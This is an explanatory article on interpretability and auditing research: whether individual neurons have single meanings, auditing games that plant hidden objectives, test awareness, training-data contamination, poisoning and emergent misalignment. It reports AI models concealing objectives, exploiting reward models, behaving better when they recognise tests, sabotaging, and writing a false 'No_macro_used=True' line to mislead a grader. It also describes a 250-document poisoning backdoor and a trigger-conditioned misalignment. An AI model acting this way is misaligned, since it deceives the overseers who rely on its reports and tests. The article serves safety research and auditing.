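The margin of 4 points covers only sampling error, and the criterion is a larger source of doubt. A stricter judge who rejected one in five of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata accepted would get 56%, far outside the range. Cammarata acknowledges that the Qwen figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation has to be before the judge ignores it. One of his examples is a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other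 technology of the period. Suppose such a neuron is active on 100 passages. The 20 strongest are about the *Titanic*, the next 50 about other voyages and the last 30 about steam engines. A judge who reads only the top 20 would find one meaning, while one who reads all 100 might find three, or might group them as "the age of steamships" and still find one.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised this objection soon after the essay appeared. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The tools can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. Cammarata found that some seemingly unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding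 text.

Many reports compare these results with OpenAI's 2023 project, which found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the 90% figure counts poles. Even the 1.7% and 70% figures, both for GPT-2 XL, measure different things. The 2023 scores measured how well GPT-4 could predict activations from its own explanations, so a neuron with one clear meaning failed if GPT-4 described it badly. The 2026 work tested whether a neuron had one main meaning, which it can have even if nobody can predict its activations accurately.

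The 2023 result also depended on the threshold, and about five times as many neurons passed the most generous measure as passed a cut-off of 0.8. A proper comparison would mean repeating the 2023 test on GPT-2 XL with a better model writing the explanations, and applying the 2026 criterion to something that should fail it, such as random mixtures of neurons. Heap and colleagues' experiments with random networks showed why such a control matters.

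### How few neurons a task needs

Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had returned to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which compared them with SAE features as parts of a circuit. The researchers came from Stanford University and the non-profit Transluce, and ICML, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Each sentence had a partner that switched the subject between singular and plural, such as "The parent". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb.

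The team chose its circuits on 300 such pairs for each of four sentence types, and tested them on 40 new pairs. To test a circuit, it set everything outside the circuit to average values and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. Let *m* be the score for the correct verb minus the score for the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with nothing),

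where "nothing" means that every candidate part has its average value. Suppose *m* is 5 for the full model, 1 with nothing and 4.8 with only the circuit. The faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. For the opposite test, completeness, the team set the circuit itself to average values and kept the rest. If *m* then falls to 1.2, the same formula gives 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

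In earlier comparisons, circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two choices of method. One was to measure a neuron layer's output after the layer's final weights had mixed the neurons together. That output is in the same space as the residual stream, where a single dimension need not mean anything. When the team used the neurons' activations from before the mixing, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

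The team also changed how it chose the neurons. It scored each one by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two sentences by the effect of a small change in its activation on *m*. A neuron with activations of 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and an effect of 0.4 per unit, scores 0.8. The usual method averages the effect over several steps between the two sentences, which is slow and can be inaccurate. The team instead used RelP, which calculates the effect once, in a copy of the model whose curved functions are replaced with straight-line approximations for that input. The team still tested the chosen neurons in the original model.

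With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, and neurons did as well as SAE features from the published Llama Scope collection. The team found the same on two Gemma models. The team also repeated an Anthropic study in which a model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons carried out particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

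This removes one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs, since neurons need no extra training and leave no error term. But it does not show that each of the 200 neurons has a plain meaning, because 200 thoroughly polysemantic neurons could get the same scores if each had the right effect on the output for these sentences.

### Predicting when a neuron is active

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check, but its tests are stricter than those in his audit.

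The team first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those neurons each time the model ran, which raised the model's average prediction error by 2.9%. This partly justifies ignoring weak activations when describing a neuron, because the model seems to depend on them very little. But an average can hide serious damage in rare cases. The average error would also rise by 2.9% if the error doubled on 2.9% of the tokens and stayed the same on the rest, assuming the affected tokens started with an average error.

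The team next traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output, rather than asking whether all the texts that activate it are about the same thing. It then grouped these patterns into modes, or kinds of use. Most neurons had only one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is more modest than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

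AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since few random passages mention Colorado. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah. The model would also be less reliable at picking out activating passages in ordinary use, where strong activations are rare. Suppose 10 passages in 10,000 activate a neuron, and the model misclassifies 5% of those that do and 5% of those that don't. It would pick out 9 or 10 of the 10, but also about 500 others, so only about 2% of its selections would be right.

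Two other tests of the descriptions were stricter. In one, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. In the other, models used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard to do with a description that merely sounded right. But such a text shows only that the description captures one thing the neuron responds to, and there may be others.

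The descriptions work best for strong activations, and the team found that most of a neuron's effect came from the highest and lowest 3% of its activations. The descriptions are therefore suited to explaining what a model usually does, but an auditor looking for a rare fault has more reason to worry about the remaining activations.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

The inputs that activate a neuron may look unrelated even though its effect is always the same. An active neuron in a transformer adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The activation can scale or reverse this contribution but cannot otherwise change it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them, using the J-lens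 to put the contributions into words.

One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, so the neuron has a single function only when judged by its output. An earlier automated description of what activates the neuron does not include "John", so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the connection.

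Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not directly test Cammarata's 90%, because he judged what activates a neuron, while they accept that neurons often respond to unrelated inputs and examine what a neuron contributes once active. The J-lens may also make neurons look simpler than they are, because it would not list a second contribution that no single token describes.

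They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. If this holds generally, researchers will not need a new dictionary for each layer.

Their third result limits what anyone can learn from one neuron. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because no single neuron held the fact. The separate contributions were still readable, since those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap try using such neurons in safety work.

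### Readable parts in unreadable combinations

Nanda's larger worry is that understanding each neuron may not be enough to understand the model. Hindustan Times gives the absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The bank's toy network had the same problem on a small scale, since the district's effects on two neurons cancelled out.

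GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and studying each pair for one minute would take about 90,000 years of continuous work. Most pairs have no important connection and can be ignored, but researchers still have to find out which pairs those are.

Cammarata thinks this will get easier as research proceeds. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle in which each piece researchers place limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. He suggests that understanding a whole network may even be easier than isolating one vague concept, such as deception. Arora and Tigges offer some support by explaining neurons partly through their connections. But nobody has assembled such explanations into an account of a whole language model, and Cammarata calls this part of his argument highly speculative.

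Other experts were also doubtful in October. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Potts's complaint that the essay was a hunch has less force now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements. Hilton's figure can only be a rough estimate, and it does not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone could label most of a model's neurons and still be able to explain almost none of its behaviour.

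Opinions also differed between interpretability researchers and others. According to a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI staff outside interpretability were celebrating the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling it "fine". Nanda said it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Dean Ball called the day of its publication possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning, but in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* he wrote that Cammarata might well be wrong, or might be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them.

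### What would decide between the two accounts

Repeated training runs could help distinguish superposition from recursive generalisation. If networks pair features arbitrarily, the pairs should change from run to run. In a layer of 800 neurons, two features that are each assigned to one neuron at random would share it in about one run in 800. If cat faces and car fronts shared a neuron in four runs out of ten, chance would be a very poor explanation. Researchers would also have to test other pairs that occur together just as rarely, such as cats and violins, because superposition also tends to pair features that rarely occur together. If those pairs shared neurons just as often, the result would not support Cammarata.

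Researchers can also test the two accounts on checkpoints saved during training. Recursive generalisation predicts that a neuron will respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", while arbitrary packing predicts no such intermediate step. Cammarata says he has seen this kind of growth everywhere he has looked. An independent team could check by choosing neurons at random from a fully open model and writing down the expected steps before examining the earlier checkpoints. The accounts also differ about neurons in later layers. If superposition is right, some of these neurons should recover a feature from a mixture spread over several unrelated neurons, and changing that mixture should change their activations.

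Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store features in superposition, so the dispute is about how much superposition large networks contain. Some neurons' meanings could have broadened through generalisation while other neurons hold arbitrary mixtures of features, and the proportion of each could depend on the layer or the architecture.

Gao's standard for explanations suggests how to test the separate question of whether the neurons are clean enough to be useful. Researchers would describe every neuron in a model, predict every activation from the descriptions alone, and run the model with the predicted values. They would then repeat this for SAE features and for random directions. Tigges and colleagues have tried the replacement with single neurons and strong activations. If every neuron were replaced at once, errors in one layer would pass into the next, and any combinations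 the descriptions missed would show up as worse performance.

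## Can looking inside reveal a fault hidden from ordinary tests?

Developers test a chatbot mainly by sending it requests and judging the answers. These behavioural tests are easy to run and catch many problems. Labelling every neuron in a model would do little for safety if the tests found all its serious faults. But they miss some problems, and researchers have begun to measure how many of those they can find by looking inside the model.

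### Why a clean test result can mislead

A test covers only a sample of possible requests. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a share *q* of requests. The chance that *n* random requests all get harmless answers is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a model answers 0.3% of requests harmfully, the chance that 1,000 test requests all get harmless answers is about 5%. A developer who sees 1,000 harmless answers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But if users send 10 million requests a day, a rate just under 0.3% still means almost 30,000 harmful answers daily.

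The calculation also depends on users' requests resembling the test requests, so it reveals little about a fault with an unusual trigger. In January 2024 Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to act maliciously in secret. Safety training failed to remove the deception. Three months later the company reported that a simple probe on the activations could detect when these models were about to behave dangerously.

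More tests don't help if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did before Anthropic steered it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a similar result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. The model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from its written reasoning, and less often when they added them. Barez and colleagues conclude that standard behavioural measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, cannot be relied on to detect a model that behaves well only to hide its aims.

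A model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for this unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put activations into words. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA text showed signs of test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test. The NLA text showed the same signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations.

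Nobody can compare these readings with what the model represented about its situation. But the readings became more frequent when the team steered Opus towards test awareness, and tended to become less frequent when the team rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. The team treats the readings as a way to compare tests, not as a measure of how often Opus represents its situation as a possible test.

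### How an auditing game works

To test whether examining a model's internals exposes faults that conversation misses, researchers need a model whose faults they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who have not been told about the flaw try to find it. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can count how often investigators find it and compare the tools they use.

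The result is worthless if the investigators learn the answer in some other way. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes precautions against this. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could examine medical prediction models only by running code that sent them inputs. The researchers had planted the flaws inside the tool that ran this code. They made sure that a flawed model's replies had the same form as those of its clean version, and that error messages revealed nothing about the flaw. A program also counted every attempt to look inside the tool instead of querying the model, and the researchers read each one.

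### The model that exploited its reward

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model's training text included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as a preference against advising people to see a doctor. In the second, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

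This makes the flaw hard to identify from conversation alone. An auditor may notice that one answer adds chocolate to an omelette and another leaves out medical advice, but not see a connection. To succeed, the auditor has to discover that both come from the same hidden objective of doing whatever the reward model is thought to score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had done to it, and three found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, write that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. An auditor who has only a model's weights could not use that approach.

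Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs neither the weights nor the data. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's answer. The model was trained to conceal information when writing as the assistant, so that information may appear when it writes as the user.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. People also can't play again once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools fairly. Researchers have therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each investigation afresh.

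### Reading the model or searching its data

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave the Marks model to auditing agents and found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. The interpretability result also depended on the training data. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same text as the model, including the invented Oxford documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents.

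An SAE trained on the incriminating documents can learn a feature for their subject, so an auditor who finds that feature has in a sense searched the documents indirectly. The auditor's success therefore doesn't show that the SAE would have revealed the flaw if nobody had known which text to train it on.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two sources of evidence more carefully. They trained an NLA and a new SAE on general text without the Oxford documents. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. An agent succeeded if it established in its report that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a known phenomenon, not just that it had odd habits.

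| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the hidden objective | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit, since search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining and post-training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success where the agent had no training data, it asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and ran the NLA on the answer. The NLA's output described adding chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea that connected this habit to the others.

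Agents with all the training data did worse than agents with only the pretraining text. Those with all the data searched mainly in the post-training data, where they expected to find the cause of bad behaviour. Those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. For this flaw, a good search of the right data was enough, and looking inside the model added nothing.

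The NLA result without data is the clearest evidence so far that an internal tool can expose a concealed objective. However, each NLA begins as a copy of the model under investigation, so this one had already learned from the Oxford documents before its own training began. Its text might partly reflect those documents as well as the activation it was describing. The tool is therefore not independent of the model, but the result still has practical value because a company could use the same method on its own model.

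The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on activations just before the middle of the network produced the revealing descriptions, while descriptions from one trained two thirds of the way through named particular biases but never mentioned reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had picked the earlier layer because previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, a hint that an auditor of an unknown model would not have. They also changed the earlier marking rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, then checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand.

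### Fifty-six models and fourteen planted behaviours

One model with one flaw can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. They made each one by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into the code.

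They taught each behaviour in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other set learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. Many of these models confessed when asked directly, which would have made the game too easy, so the team trained them not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method used only examples of answers without a confession. The stronger one, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching and two ways of training against confession give 56 models.

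The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model and write its instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 investigations for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Uses activations? | Success rate |
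|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer the auditor has begun, with varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools work by taking the model out of its usual role, not by looking inside it, although an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them either. They depended on varied prompts that a second language model wrote. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than conversation alone.

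The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations with the same milder training. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

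Internal tools can help find a behaviour that conversation nearly always misses. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed particular laws. For one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features for regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 runs. But with two of the tools that use no activations, it did so in 15.

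Another planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped find it. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

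### When a useful reading goes to waste

Some tools that gave good clues in separate tests did not help the investigator agent, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, it never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misconduct it had not been trained to commit, and the agent then followed these false leads. An auditor who expects a dishonest model is especially at risk of being misled, because a false confession matches what they expect to find.

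A correct clue may also fail to suggest the right explanation. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked the model general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether it was writing the expected results directly into its code.

These failures depend partly on the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help. The low scores for internal tools therefore don't establish a fixed limit on how much information activations contain. But they do show that demonstrating a tool on a chosen example is not enough, and that someone also has to use it without knowing the answer.

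Researchers have also compared internal methods with simpler ones outside auditing games. In their post of 23 November 2026 on applications of neurons, Shone and Dunlap reported that single neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, so a readable neuron is not necessarily the best detector. SAE features have similarly performed poorly against ordinary probes.

Tests of unlearning give a better reason to look inside. Unlearning methods try to remove selected knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon, from a trained model. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A behavioural test can't easily distinguish hiding from removal, because the model fails to answer in both cases. The difference matters if an attacker can later recover the knowledge. Traces of it inside a model do not prove that anyone could recover it, but they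 are a reason to test whether someone could.

### What planted flaws say about natural ones

Planted flaws may well be easier to find than faults that arise on their own in commercial models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they explicitly trained their models to show narrow behaviours. They cite a 2025 finding by Julian Minder and colleagues that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A fault that developed gradually, from many kinds of text and several stages of training, might not leave such a compact trace.

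The success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across all tools, it averaged 51.3% for models that had learned the 14 behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confession. It averaged 22.2% for models that had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. On this second group, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is closer to a leading model with a natural fault, or whether either is close.

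AuditBench also doesn't show how often an investigator would accuse a sound model, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. A company deciding whether to delay a release would need to know this. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included sound models in a smaller test of Anthropic's own auditing methods. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and accused neither of the two harmless ones.

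The auditor caught all three saboteurs, but three cases are too few to establish a high detection rate. If the true rate were only 37%, an auditor would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to open sabotage, which they think their audit would detect in current Claude models.

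A negative result is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit finds a share *d* of such faults without ever accusing a sound model. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a fault is

0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9).

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault and an audit finds nothing, that chance falls to 6.7% with the 35.5% detection rate of conversation alone, or to 4.5% with the 58.0% rate of the best AuditBench tool. The audit is worth doing, but it doesn't show that the model is sound. These probabilities are too low if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones.

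Repeating an audit can catch a fault that one run misses by chance, but not a fault that the method cannot detect. The AuditBench investigator, using conversation alone, found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. It found another, agreeing with users who were wrong, in only 17 of 64, so several attempts would probably catch that behaviour too.

### Replies in Russian

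Researchers have also used interpretability tools on faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt entirely in English. During the pre-release audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to five such conversations.

In each case, the NLA text referred to the eventual language long before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. One prompt that led to a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but that word doesn't seem to have caused the switch, because references to Russian appeared before it and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to represent the user as a native Russian speaker from very slight cues.

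This suggested a mistake in the training data. If someone had translated the prompts of some foreign-language conversations into English but left the answers in the original language, training would have rewarded the model for guessing a user's native language from an English prompt. The team searched the data and found such examples. Researchers would have to repeat the relevant training without these examples to confirm that they caused the fault, but the prediction was specific enough to make the explanation convincing.

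The case counters the objection that internal tools work only on artificial flaws. It is weaker evidence that they can find a hidden fault, because anyone who saw the Russian replies knew that something was wrong. The NLA helped to locate the cause, which the training data then confirmed.

Other natural faults have been harder to explain. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as it used live websites. They gave it a list of the actions available on each page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. It often tried to type in a search box that didn't exist. A probe could partly predict these errors before the model wrote its first word. Given one invented and one valid action, the probe rated the invented one as more likely to be an error 80% of the time.

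Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At the original error rate, steering 1,000 actions would correct about 277 of the 326 invented ones and spoil about 47 of the 674 valid ones. Steering became much less effective after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Adjusting particular attention heads and neuron layers fixed at most 8.9% of the errors, and no readable SAE feature explained them. This fault, too, could be found without looking inside the model, since a simple program could compare each action with the list.

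The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, came closer to finding something hidden. Mythos had instructions to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. A careful reader could see that Mythos had broken the rule, but not why it had added the false statement. The NLA text described the line as a way to mislead the grader, an idea that appeared nowhere in the model's written output.

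Researchers can compare an NLA's claims about the text a model is reading with the text itself, and a substantial number are false. The same may be true of its claims about the model's reasons, but in a case like this researchers have no correct answer to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to general themes that recur over several words than to any single claim, and they recommend using other methods to test what an NLA suggests.

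## Does knowing the training tell you how a model will behave?

When Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, researchers traced the fault to badly translated conversations in its training data. They knew what the model had done and were looking for the cause. Someone deciding whether to trust a new model has the harder task of using a description of its training to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet. The description is most useful for judging test scores.

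### Skill or prior exposure

A high test score is evidence of skill only if the model did not train on the answers. Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or answers were in the training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, became a standard way to compare models. Each task comes from a real bug in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Because the projects are public, their code and release notes are likely to be in any large collection of web text.

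OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the reviews found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and others checked for functions that the task description never mentioned. One task's tests reject any repair that lacks a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gives.

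A model that has never seen the original repair should nearly always fail such a task, so a pass is a sign of exposure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case the tests required a particular parameter, and the model's written reasoning gave the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. The best published score had risen six percentage points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and exposure to 31 tasks could produce a gain of that size. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the names and earlier models may also have seen some of the repairs.

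OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies. GPT-5 had the official repair for each task and 15 turns to get the models to produce details it had not supplied. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced original repairs or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and repair when given only the task's identification number.

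Questioning can prove exposure but not rule it out, since a model may have learned from a text that it cannot recite. A developer with the training data can search for the tasks directly, though a simple search will miss a paraphrase. The search also doesn't show how much exposure raised the score. Suppose a model solves 95% of the 150 tasks that were in its data and 70% of the other 350. Its overall score is

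0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%.

The 70% may understate the model's skill. Well-known faults may be easier to repair as well as more common in web text, which would make the unseen tasks harder than average.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. It later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Training records can therefore remove one reason to doubt a score, but the test itself may still be bad.

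### Two hundred and fifty documents

Contamination is usually an accident, but in data poisoning, someone plants text in the training data to change the model. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, and repeated each training run with different random choices. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size.

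The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training text, that is

smallest model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000;

largest model: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000.

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect.

Disclosure rules tend to ask for a summary of the main data sources, but even an accurate summary could give no hint of this kind of poisoning. If a developer listed every source that supplied at least 0.1% of the largest model's text, the cut-off would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times the combined size of the planted documents. Lowering the cut-off would not help much, because an attacker could post the documents on a large website that the summary already names. Even access to the full data would help only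 if the auditor could recognise the planted documents.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to teach something subtler or to affect a much larger model. The documents would make up one in every 14 million of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's final mix. Later training might also weaken the effect, although Anthropic's safety training failed to remove the deception from its sleeper agents.

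### Flawed code and hostile answers

An auditor can read every training example, see what is wrong with each one, and still fail to predict how the model will behave. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model wrote insecure code. But about 20% of its answers were also misaligned on eight selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

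The control experiments show that an auditor could have predicted little of this from the code. A model trained on secure code behaved normally. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user said they needed it for a computer security class. It behaved almost normally outside programming, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the wider change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters, since giving insecure code to someone who asked for it is helpful, while slipping it to someone who did not is malicious.

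In another version of the training data, the code was insecure only when the request contained a certain trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and hardly any without it, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. These researchers understood how fine-tuning works and had a description of the data, yet Owain Evans, who led the work, reported that they found the real results highly surprising.

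Later work makes it unlikely that the result was a quirk of one model or one kind of data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. An OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in the misaligned models. The team also found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

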